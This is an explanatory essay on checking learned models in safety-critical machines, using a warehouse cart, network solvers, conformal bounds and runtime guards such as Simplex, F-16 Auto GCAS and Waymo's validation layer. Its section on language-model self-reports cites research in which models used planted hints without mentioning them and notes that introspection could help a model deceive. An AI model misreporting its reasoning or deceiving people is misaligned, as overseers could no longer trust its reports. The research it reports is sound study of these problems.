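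Suppose the cart's software must decide whether to replace itself with a new version that will release the brakes whenever it has proved that doing so is safe. The old version cannot check those proofs in advance, so to approve the replacement on these grounds, it has to prove that anything the new version proves is true. If both versions use T, Löb's theorem blocks this. The old version could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

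The obstacle concerns blanket trust in proofs that nobody has seen yet, so a machine can still check a particular proof line by line. A small checker that the machine is never allowed to change could examine each new proof before the brakes are released, much as Rocq's kernel does for machine-written proofs. People would have to justify trusting the checker on other grounds, such as its small size and long record. Engineers can also prove a limit on all future changes in advance, as with the capped estimate of b. The theorem is therefore a much stronger objection to a machine that is the sole judge of its own rewrites than to one that changes within limits proved by others.

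### What language models report about themselves

Language models learned from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can imitate such descriptions without any access to their own processing. A model's description of itself may therefore not reflect how it works, even though plain words would make it a convenient self-model.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four conditions for a report to count as introspection:

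- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the internal state it describes, and would change if that state changed.
- The influence is internal, so the model isn't just drawing conclusions from its own earlier output.
- The model represents the state as a state of its own before it puts it into words.

To test the second and third conditions, Lindsey altered the models' internal activity. For example, he recorded the activity produced by text in capital letters, subtracted the activity produced by a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before its own output could have given it a clue.

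With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm", and that the models often added details nobody could verify. The models tested date from 2025, and the most capable did best, so newer ones may well do better. But a self-report that misses four out of five deliberate disturbances, even with the best settings, is not usable as a safety monitor.

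Further evidence suggests the effect is real but narrow. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports a causal link between internal disturbances and a model's reports when the visible text stayed the same. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept a minimal case of introspection in which a model correctly inferred its temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks words). They reject another case, in which a model explained how it had written something "creative". If the first model inferred its temperature by reading its own text, Lindsey's third condition would exclude that case too.

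The evidence on models' explanations of their own decisions is less encouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in questions, models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases. Overall, the survey finds mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their internal states. An inspector who asked such a model why it braked late might get a fluent answer that leaves out the actual cause.

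### Predictable to itself and to others

Thórisson claims that self-modelling makes a system more predictable, but he does not say to whom. In his analogy, people who have known a grandmother all their lives can predict that she won't rob a bank. But they rely on their own model of her, which comes from long acquaintance and from knowing other people, and her opinion of herself plays little part in it.

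Experiments on language models can measure the gap. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. Researchers took this as a sign of introspection, because the model seemed to have information that its behaviour did not reveal. If so, the result is a problem for outsiders, because the system could predict something about itself that they could not. Another study attributes most of a similar advantage to a model resembling itself more than it resembles other models. If that is right, an outsider with a sufficiently similar model could share the advantage.

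Self-modelling can make a machine harder for others to predict. Nivel and colleagues expect AERA to act differently when a situation recurs if it has learned something since. They still want it to reach its goals consistently, so its results might become more predictable while its actions become less so. The actions also matter when a cart shares an aisle with people, because someone who has seen it pass on the left a hundred times may step to the right, expecting it to pass on the left again.

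Thórisson's better point is that people can look inside a machine. This works if the self-model is readable, like Chen and Tan's joint axes or Fisher's rule about the antenna. AERA's individual models are readable too, but a deployed system could have thousands of them. Readability doesn't guarantee that the self-model drives the machine's behaviour. Landauer and Bellman get that guarantee for software by construction. For language models, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes testing whether the same internal machinery produces both the decision and the report about it. This would let an outsider check the connection without relying on the report's content.

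Unlike brakes, an AI model that accurately predicts its own behaviour might also have a motive to misreport it. Lindsey notes that better introspection could let a model explain its decisions more truthfully, but might also help it deceive people.

Outsiders can still check a self-model they cannot read if the machine must record its predictions in advance. Before each stop, the cart could log its predicted stopping distance, and an independent sensor could measure the actual distance. A growing gap between the two would show that the self-model no longer matched the cart, whether because of worn brake pads or a bad update. The log would not show how the cart would behave after a kind of damage it has never had, and it would not help if the cart failed to brake at all.

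## Checking a model that nobody wrote

Comparing a cart's logged predictions with its actual stops is testing, which works on any model, whether or not people can read it. Engineers can also prove properties of a network's weights, bound its prediction errors, or try to work out what it has learned. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines verification broadly enough to include all four methods, but they can support very different claims.

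### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a frozen model runs for n hours without a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, or about 3. Any rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure with at least 95% probability, so n failure-free hours support a rate below 3/n at 95% confidence.

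The cart would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to support the FAA's figure of one in a billion. Ten thousand carts running day and night would take 34 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the model restarts the count unless engineers can show that the old hours still apply.

A long failure-free record is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to expect. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the chance of another n hours without a failure after n failure-free hours is only one half.

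Butler and Finelli pointed out that the same arithmetic applies to hand-written software. It is a bigger problem for learned models because there is usually less other evidence about them. Testing works well for modest targets. For example, testing a hundred carts for 12.5 days can support a claimed rate of one failure in 10,000 hours.

Test hours are evidence only about the conditions tested. Simulation produces hours faster, but it measures how often the system fails in the simulator. Wang and colleagues add that when the simulator is itself a learned model, its value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system under test and whether it covers the operating domain. If engineers trained the simulator on the cart's own dry-floor recordings, the cart would pass every simulated stop.

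### How a solver proves something about a network

Network verification covers every input in a stated range, including those that nobody tries. The solver treats the network as one large formula. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, so each unit is either off (zero) or on (equal to z). Suppose training has produced this very small network, which predicts the cart's stopping distance from its speed:

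d(v) = 1.25·max(0, v) + 2.5·max(0, v − 10).

The claim to prove is that d is never less than v²/8, the wet-floor stopping distance, at any speed from 0 to 20 m/s.

1. The solver first bounds each unit. The first unit ranges from 0 to 20 and the second from 0 to 10, so d lies between 0 and 50. This is true but too loose, because at 20 m/s the claim requires at least 50.
2. It then splits the problem. Up to 10 m/s the second unit is off and the network is the straight line 1.25v. Above 10 m/s the unit is on and the network is the line 3.75v − 25.
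3. It checks each line against the curve v²/8. The curve bends upwards, so a line that meets it at both ends of an interval cannot fall below it in between. The first line meets the curve at 0 and 10 m/s and the second at 10 and 20 m/s, which proves the claim.

If the second weight were 2.4 instead of 2.5, the network would predict 49 m at 20 m/s, and the solver would return that speed as a counterexample.

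Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so the 100-unit network from the discussion of determinism could need 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Solvers avoid most of this work by showing that many units stay on, or stay off, over the whole range of inputs. For the rest, they can replace the bend in max(0, z) with straight lines above and below it, which gives a sound abstraction of the network. They split a unit into two cases only if the bound from these lines is too loose.

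The tool α,β-CROWN works this way and runs on graphics processors. It came first in the annual contest for such tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the contest.

### From ACAS Xu to image classifiers

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace its lookup table. Each network has 300 units in six layers, takes five numbers that describe the encounter, and returns a score for each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

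In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used an early solver, Reluplex, to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that the network never returns "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The original runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query.

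Even a full set of proofs would not show that two aircraft stay apart. Each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, but whether the aircraft miss each other depends on how they then move. Proving that they stay apart requires combining the network with a model of motion like the one behind the ACAS X safe regions.

The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Each query about it tests whether slight changes to one picture could alter the network's answer. Some queries cover changes to a single pixel, and others cover changes to all 150,528 input values.

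A model's size is a poor guide to what solvers can prove about it, because the queries about images cover very small changes. One benchmark for an indoor robot's camera uses shifts as small as a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations as small as 0.00025 degrees, far less than the shaking of a camera on a moving cart. Another benchmark uses two transformers that its designers made shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible. These classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so an answer can still be wrong even if a solver proves that a small disturbance won't change it.

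The harder problem is stating the property when the input is an image. A benchmark about an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway avoids this by using a second network to generate the camera image from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the other two vary the appearance of the scene. The solver then checks the generator and the controller as one network. Its proof covers all the images the generator can produce, but these probably don't include wet taxiways if the generator wasn't trained on them.

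Solvers also have bugs. VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification, gives 10 points for a right answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. Because nobody knows the right answer to most hard queries, some benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes one benchmark in which every property was false, so any "proof" probably revealed a bug.

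Rounding is another problem, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic and the deployed network rounds. The two-unit network above has no margin at 20 m/s, so a rounding error could push its prediction slightly below 50 m and make the theorem false for the running code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports on tools that analyse the rounded computation. They solved less than 10% of the problems that involved whole networks, and networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what they could handle. An easier remedy is to prove a slightly stronger claim, such as d ≥ v²/8 + 0.1, and show separately that rounding cannot lower the prediction by more than 10 cm.

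### Bounds before the fact and intervals from past errors

Engineers can sometimes calculate how wrong a prediction could be before anyone acts on it. This is an a priori error bound. Suppose they tested a network at speed u and measured its error there as e. At a nearby speed v, its error is at most

|e| + (L + M)·|v − u|,

where L is the fastest that the true stopping distance can change with speed and M is the fastest that the prediction can. A solver can find M, which is 3.75 for the two-unit network. L has to come from physics. The stopping distance v²/(2b) changes at the rate v/b, which is at most 20/4 = 5 on a given floor if b is at least 4 m/s². With a test every 0.2 m/s, no speed is more than 0.1 m/s from a test, so the error can grow by at most 0.9 m between tests.

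The bound widens as a query moves away from the tests, so the cart can detect when the bound is too wide to use. But the value of L depends on a person's assumption that b ≥ 4, so the bound no longer holds if spilled oil reduces b below 4.

Conformal prediction needs no physics. An engineer tests the model on 199 recorded stops that played no part in training and ranks its errors by size. If the next stop is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the 200 stops is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. That error therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 190th smallest recorded error. If the 190th smallest is 1 m, a prediction of 25 m becomes 25 ± 1 m.

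This argument holds for any model, however opaque, but a wet stop is not exchangeable with the 199 dry ones before it. Ghosh points out more generally that conformal guarantees are weakest when new actions and abnormal events shift the distribution, which is when they matter most in critical systems.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over all stops. If 4% of stops are wet, the interval can be wrong on every wet stop and still be right 95% of the time overall. Like testing, conformal prediction also needs about a billion recorded stops to give an error limit that fails only once in a billion stops.

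### A cooling model with stated limits

Ghosh's main example of a model with an a priori bound comes from earlier work on cooling data centres. Ghosh (2013), in *Transient reduced-order convective heat transfer modeling for a data center*, built a model from measured temperatures to find cooling settings that save energy, and to estimate how long operators have to respond after a power cut. It uses proper orthogonal decomposition:

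1. Record temperatures under several known settings and subtract their average, T₀.
2. Find the patterns ψ₁, ψ₂, … that account for the most variation. Each has a number λᵢ that measures its share.
3. Keep the first k patterns and write any new set of temperatures as T₀ + b₁ψ₁ + … + bₖψₖ. Interpolate between the recorded settings to find the coefficients b.

The patterns left out provide an error estimate. A US patent that describes what appears to be the same method, *Systems and methods for intelligent controls for optimal resource allocation*, gives it as

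E = c₀(λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + … + λₙ)

for settings inside the recorded range, where n is the total number of patterns and c₀ is a constant. Outside that range, a longer formula based on the physics of heat flow applies.

Ghosh's 2026 essay gives the model's certified error as a few per cent inside the range and about 10% outside it, with larger errors in some places. Outside the range, predictions could be trusted for at most some tens of seconds. The essay's references for this case are unfinished, but the original papers give comparable accuracy figures. *Reduced-order modeling framework for improving spatial resolution* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2013) reports typical (root-mean-square) errors of about 5% in predicted temperatures at server-rack outlets. *Proper Orthogonal Decomposition-Based Modeling Framework for Improving Spatial Resolution* (Ghosh and Joshi, 2014) reports a typical error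 of 1.9% and a maximum of 3.2% for places without a sensor.

The patent's method learned processor temperatures from 12 combinations of air temperature and water pressure, then predicted them at three others. When the computing workload was the same as in the recordings, typical errors were between 1.75% and 3.38%, well inside the stated bound of 10%. When the model had learned from a steady workload and the servers ran a web crawler, whose demands change rapidly, the largest error was 20.8%. Slightly distorting a familiar workload put 7% to 13% of predictions outside the bound. If a prediction of 60 °C were 20.8% too low, the processor would actually be at 76 °C, above the limit of 65 °C.

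The bound gave no warning because the model's inputs were the cooling settings, and a query could fall within their recorded range even when the workload was unlike anything in the recordings. The patent proposes adding an input for how fast the workload varies, much as the cart's model needs an input for wetness.

The bound was also partly a summary of past errors, as a conformal interval is, and so was less analytical than it looks. Engineers chose c₀ by fitting the formula to errors measured in the same facility. According to the patent, this fitting "reduces the effectiveness of the a priori framework".

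A low average error can also hide large local errors. A related model that Samadiani, Joshi and colleagues describe in *Reduced order thermal modeling of data centers via distributed sensor data* had an average error of 0.68 °C but was wrong by around 8 °C in places.

### Predict or decline

Ghosh bases an acceptance test on the cooling work. For every action it proposes, a model must either "predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or declare that it cannot". The spread of an ensemble's predictions does not count as a certificate, because it tends to rise with error but does not guarantee a limit on that error.

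Ghosh thinks the cooling model passed. That is hard to reconcile with the web-crawler result, where errors reached twice the stated bound at settings inside the recorded range. Ghosh also knows of no accepted method for giving a neural model this kind of certificate for each query, so few learned models could pass for now.

In 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland described an early face-recognition system with a simple way to reject images that were not faces. The system represented each face as a weighted sum of standard patterns and rejected any image that the patterns could not reproduce closely. A cart could check pictures of the floor in the same way and slow down when one looks unfamiliar, though a wet floor that looks dry would pass the check.

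A model that always declines to predict would pass the test as worded but be useless, so Ghosh also asks for informative refusals. The refusals have to come early too. If the cart is moving at 20 m/s on a wet floor and the model declines to predict when the obstacle is 40 m away, the cart can no longer stop in time. The test is a good standard for a model, but it makes a machine safe only when the machine can do something safe after a refusal.

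### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned. If they could turn the cart's network into readable equations, an inspector could check those equations for a missing wetness term, just as they can with a hand-built model.

Probing is the simplest method. Researchers record the network's internal numbers for many pictures that people have labelled wet or dry, then train a small classifier to recover the label from those numbers. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers then edit the internal numbers from "dry" to "wet" and see whether the predicted stopping distance rises from 25 to 50 m. The dry-floor model whose wetness weight stayed at zero would fail this second check, even though a probe could find its shine reading.

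Beckmann and colleagues used both steps to find the map inside the Manhattan network trained on random walks and to show that the network relies on it. But probes can only find what people think to look for, and the model may not have kept that information. Wang and colleagues note that a compact latent state may merge two histories that are equivalent for predicting reward, even if they differ in something needed to choose a safe action.

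Circuit analysis traces how parts of a network compute the answer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The transformer had learned to turn each number into angles and add them with trigonometric identities. Large models are much harder to trace. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on one of Anthropic's models.

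Some researchers convert the whole network into a program. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, on 62 algorithmic tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their software, MIPS, simplified each network's internal state to a few whole numbers or bits, searched for formulas that reproduced every update, and wrote the result as Python code. It succeeded on 32 tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 could not solve by writing a program directly. Today's language models could probably write most of these programs without a network to study, so extraction is most useful when a network has learned something that nobody knows how to program. Those networks are also the hardest to convert. A vision network, for example, has no small set of whole-number states to recover.

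Once the code exists, engineers can verify it with the tools they use for hand-written programs. If the code then replaces the network, it has to be correct but doesn't have to match the network. But if the network stays in service, a proof about the code applies to the network only as far as the two match.

### What a readable account can leave out

Let f be the network, g the readable account and D the operating domain. A strict standard for a faithful extraction is that

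|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D,

where ε is small enough not to affect safety. If people also want to know why the network behaves as it does, changing a quantity in g should have the same effect as changing the matching internal value in f.

Researchers more often report an average match, which is much weaker. Suppose the formula v²/8 agrees with the cart's network to within 10 cm on 999 stops out of 1,000. On the other stop, a reflection causes the network to predict 20 m instead of 50 m. The formula still describes the network very well on average, but it doesn't show the error that could kill someone.

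This can happen in real networks. The Manhattan network had an accurate map, and an inspector who extracted only the map would have approved the network. Its wrong turns came from interference between stored patterns, which the inspector would have discarded as noise to get a clean map. Readable formulas can also be wrong, like the conflicting laws of gravity that Vafa and colleagues obtained from one network. With the theorem of Richens and colleagues, an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but the error bound is loose for rare events.

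In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. Understanding how a network worked allowed much shorter proofs than trying every input. But the proofs also had to allow for small, patternless errors that the explanation of the network did not cover, and in the worst case these errors added up and weakened the bound.

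For some small problems, a solver can check the strict standard directly. One benchmark in the 2026 competition approximates the taxiing controller with a set of linear formulas, each for one region of its four inputs. The solver must prove that the controller's output always stays within a stated margin of the formula. Where it succeeds, any conclusion engineers draw from the formulas and the margin also holds for the network on every image the generator can produce.

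## A verified guard over a learned model

Solvers can prove that a small network stays close to a formula, but the networks that drive vehicles are usually far too large for that. Engineers can instead leave the network unproved and restrict what it can make the machine do. The oldest design of this kind still in wide use is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. It has three parts:

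- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified;
- a simple controller, which engineers have verified and which can bring the machine to a safe state;
- a switch, which hands control to the simple controller while it can still prevent an accident.

The simple controller and the switch together form the guard. On the cart, the advanced controller could be a neural network that sets the speed from camera images, and the simple controller could apply the brakes fully. The switch needs the cart's speed, the distance to the obstacle and a value for b, but no information from inside the network.

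### The last moment to brake

Suppose the obstacle is d metres ahead and the brakes act instantly. The cart can stop in time if v²/(2b) ≤ d, so the highest safe speed is

v = √(2bd).

With a gap of 30 m and b = 4 m/s², the maximum permitted speed is √240, or about 15.5 m/s. If b = 8 m/s² were guaranteed, it would be √480, or about 21.9 m/s. A guard that cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one has to use the lower limit, which reduces the cart's permitted speed on a dry floor by 29%.

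A real switch decides at intervals, so it uses the test from the braking proof and leaves the network in control only if the cart could still stop after accelerating for one more interval. With a tenth of a second between decisions and acceleration of up to 2 m/s², this lowers the limit to 14.9 m/s. The proof does not depend on why the controller accelerates when the test allows it, so the guarantee holds even if the network is badly trained or produces random commands.

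The network must not be able to bypass or delay the switch, though. If both run on one computer and the network uses up all the processing time, the switch may act too late. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual precaution, partitioning, which protects the critical parts of a system from faults in the rest.

Engineers also need a rule for when the guard returns control to the network. Suppose the guard starts braking at 15 m/s with 30 m to go on a dry floor. After a tenth of a second, the cart has slowed more than the guard assumed and passes the test again. The network could then accelerate, fail the test and trigger the brakes again. Requiring extra margin before the network regains control prevents this jerking.

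### Four guards, one request

A Simplex switch either leaves the network alone or takes over completely. Other designs correct individual commands:

- **Shielding.** Engineers calculate in advance which actions are safe in each state of a simplified model. During operation, the shield blocks all the others.
- **Control barrier functions.** Engineers write a function h that is at least zero in safe states. For the cart it can be the distance to spare, h = d − v²/(2b). The filter picks the command closest to the network's request that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh, so the margin has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. For the cart, this limits acceleration to b(αh/v − 1).
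- **Predictive safety filters.** At every decision, the filter searches for a complete plan that begins as close as possible to the network's request and ends in a safe state. It carries out the first step and searches again. If it finds no new plan, it continues with the old one.

Suppose the cart is moving at 15 m/s, the obstacle is 30 m ahead, and the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². With b = 4, the cart would need 30.4 m to stop, so every design has to reject that action. Coasting for one interval would still be safe, because the cart would need only 29.6 m.

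| Guard | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Simplex | The guard takes control and brakes fully |
| Shield | The guard blocks "accelerate" but still allows "coast" and "brake" |
| Barrier function, with α = 2 per second | The cart brakes at 3 m/s² |
| Predictive filter | The cart accelerates at about 1 m/s² |

The barrier function intervenes earlier and more smoothly than the switch. The predictive filter interferes least here, and with a richer model it could also steer around the obstacle, but it has to solve a planning problem ten times a second. The choice between the four affects comfort and speed, but all of them assume the same value of b, so none protects the cart on a floor where the actual value is lower.

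### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a guard of this kind on fighter aircraft since 2014, although it guards a human pilot rather than a network. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) runs in the background and compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not do so in time. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

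According to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Auto GCAS targets crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. In the first save, it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", according to Air Force Magazine.

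Two later cases show why investigators can attribute saves to the guard. Popular Science reports that two pilots lost consciousness from high g-forces over a Nevada test range. The system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery, and the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving their lives. An unconscious pilot cannot pull out of a dive, so it is fairly clear that both would have crashed without the guard.

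The count of saves does not measure how often the system pulls up needlessly or fails to prevent a crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 crashes, but this figure describes its capability, not the number of crashes avoided. The military is confident enough in the system to have fitted it to the F-35, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to fit it to two more types of aircraft.

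The F-16 is easier to guard than a road vehicle for two reasons. The ground does not move, so surveyors can map it beforehand and the guard does not have to recognise it from images. Pulling up is also usually safe when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, whereas a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also checks the output of its learned driving model before the car acts on it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an onboard "validation layer" that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision.

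Some of Waymo's competitors use end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says such networks alone did not meet the company's safety standards at its scale. Axios points out that Waymo also benefits commercially from this argument, because stricter standards favour the company with the longest record.

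Waymo's layer sits where a Simplex guard would, but the company describes it as "a separate, AI-based safety system" that incorporates techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that the learned model behind the driving software also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If that model misses a pedestrian, both the proposed trajectory and the signals used to check it could be wrong. Neither article offers a proof about the layer.

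The whole system has a strong safety record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drive most. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction implies about 3 serious or fatal crashes where about 58 would be expected.

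An independent study of about 50 million driverless miles is consistent with this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

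These data support the claim that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do in these cities. They provide much less evidence about fatal crashes alone. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have only about three in 271 million miles.

The data also cannot show how much the validation layer contributes. The same crash rate could come from a mediocre driving model that the layer corrects every hour or from an excellent one that it never corrects. The cars' several kinds of sensor, their detailed maps and a driving model that does not get tired could also affect the rate. To isolate the layer's effect, Waymo could simulate the trajectories the layer rejected and report how many would have ended in a collision and how many were harmless. Neither article gives even the number of rejections.

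### Removing the guard from GURU

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports an ablation, a test that measures what a component contributes by removing it and repeating the task. The system, also called GURU, automates engineering simulations and space operations. Learned models propose actions, and a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits. Established physics software or another validated algorithm makes the final decision.

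The ablation tested the grids that divide the air around an aircraft into small cells for simulation. A good grid has to capture the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface. The full system scored 98% on this measure across 312 aircraft surfaces. Removing the rules lowered the score by 13 points to 85%, which Grosvenor and colleagues call a drop in compliance. Removing the learned representations lowered it by 23 points, and removing the learned planner lowered it by 18.

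Unlike Waymo's data, this ablation isolates the effect of the rule-based check, and it is good evidence that explicit rules can improve a learned system's output. But it measures the quality of simulation grids rather than physical harm, and it comes from the team's 2025 work with an older grid generator, so it is very weak evidence about how many accidents a guard prevents.

### The guard has to perceive the world too

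The main objection to guards is that their inputs can be wrong. The cart's guard needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from a camera network that fails to detect a pallet, the guard computes that the way is clear and lets the cart accelerate.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a world model into a local model, which describes what is around the machine now, and a domain model, which describes how those things behave. People can write a domain model for a guard, such as the braking equations, but the local model is harder. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can get its position from a conventional navigation system, so engineers can verify the whole guard. A self-driving car, however, has to find pedestrians and read traffic signs, which it usually does with learned perception.

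Several published safety rules for self-driving cars check only the car's actions. Bloomfield and Rushby object that these rules use the same local model as the main driving system, so neither accounts for a pedestrian missing from that model.

Automatic emergency braking can use simpler sensing, but it covers only some hazards. A US study sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at intersections. Engineers therefore have to choose between being able to verify the guard and making it more capable.

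Bloomfield and Rushby's answer starts with defence in depth, modelled on nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant. If conditions drift, a limitation system brings them back while the plant keeps operating. If that fails, a highly assured shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety case depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system mainly reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

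In a car, the middle layer could use learned perception, preferably with its own sensors. Its task would be simpler than the main system's, since it only has to detect that something is there and keep clear of it. Suppose the main system classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The conventional backup would detect an obstruction at close range and brake hard. The middle layer can avoid both outcomes by changing lanes earlier, without knowing what the object is.

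Because the overall guarantee comes from the backup, the middle layer needs only modest reliability. If the main system needs intervention once every 10 hours and the middle layer handles 99% of those cases, the backup brakes hard once every 1,000 hours. If the middle layer handles only 90%, the backup brakes hard once every 100 hours, which is less comfortable but does not weaken the safety guarantee.

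The second part of the answer is to give each backup a very narrow operating domain, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a micro-ODD. In dense traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking. On a highway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and slow the car. A detector would recognise the current domain and select the matching backup. Engineers would have to verify the detector as well, and Bloomfield and Rushby say only that a detector without AI is conceivable.

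This answer suits the warehouse cart well. A laser scanner can measure the distance to whatever is ahead without identifying it, and the guard can use b = 4 wherever the floor might be wet. The scanner would still miss a load that sticks out above its beam, but engineers can look for such gaps.

On a city street, a verified guard is only a partial answer, because its guarantee covers only hazards that a conventional backup can detect in time and that someone has turned into a rule. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews, and a guard that only prevents collisions would allow all of them. Still, these gaps don't justify relying on the network alone. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that critical systems need a failure rate of around one in 100 million hours, and judges that AI components alone cannot currently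 guarantee it.

### The cost of caution

A guard that always takes over early enough for a wet floor wastes time on a dry one. At 20 m/s, the cart's guard takes over when the obstacle is 53 m away, although 27.5 m would be enough on a dry floor. The network also has to take the guard into account when it chooses an action. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car that correctly works out that a manoeuvre is safe but has to choose a worse one because the first would trigger the emergency brakes.

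Frequent false alarms can be dangerous if they surprise other drivers or lead operators to switch the guard off. The F-16 system limits them by waiting until a pull-up is nearly overdue, which is possible only because it has a good map and a well-understood aircraft. On the road, middle layers and narrow domains also help limit false alarms. Waymo's record suggests that caution does not have to cause more rear-end crashes overall, since its cars were in 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than expected. However, this was the smallest reduction for any type of injury crash the company lists, and the figure does not show how many of those crashes followed hard braking.

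### Safe steps that add up to danger

A guard usually checks one action at a time. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that a series of acceptable actions can still end badly. A car may merge a little assertively without hitting anyone but still cause a chain of sudden braking behind it. A car that keeps waiting for a perfectly safe gap may block the junction or provoke other drivers into less predictable behaviour.

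This objection applies to everything except the property that the guard enforces. The cart's test checks one interval at a time, but passing it also leaves the cart able to stop afterwards, so by induction the cart never hits the obstacle. The property does not require the cart to make progress, so a cart that waits behind an abandoned pallet all day still satisfies the guard. Sifakis makes the general point that constraints which must always hold can prevent bad outcomes but do not ensure progress.

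Ma and colleagues want the machine to store near misses, recoveries and the assumptions that failed, and to use them in later decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a simpler measure that people can check. Suppose the guard must prevent collisions with pedestrians, and the car is also supposed to stay a metre away from them. Breaking the one-metre rule does not call for an emergency stop, but engineers can count how often it happens. Frequent violations may point to a dirty sensor if they come from one car, or to a design flaw if they occur across the fleet. These counts can reveal a slow build-up of risk, but only for quantities that somebody decided to monitor.

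### A guard with a wrong model

The proof about the guard assumes that b, the cart's braking deceleration, is at least 4 m/s². If spilled oil reduces b to 1 m/s², a cart that starts braking at 15.5 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, hits it at 13.4 m/s.

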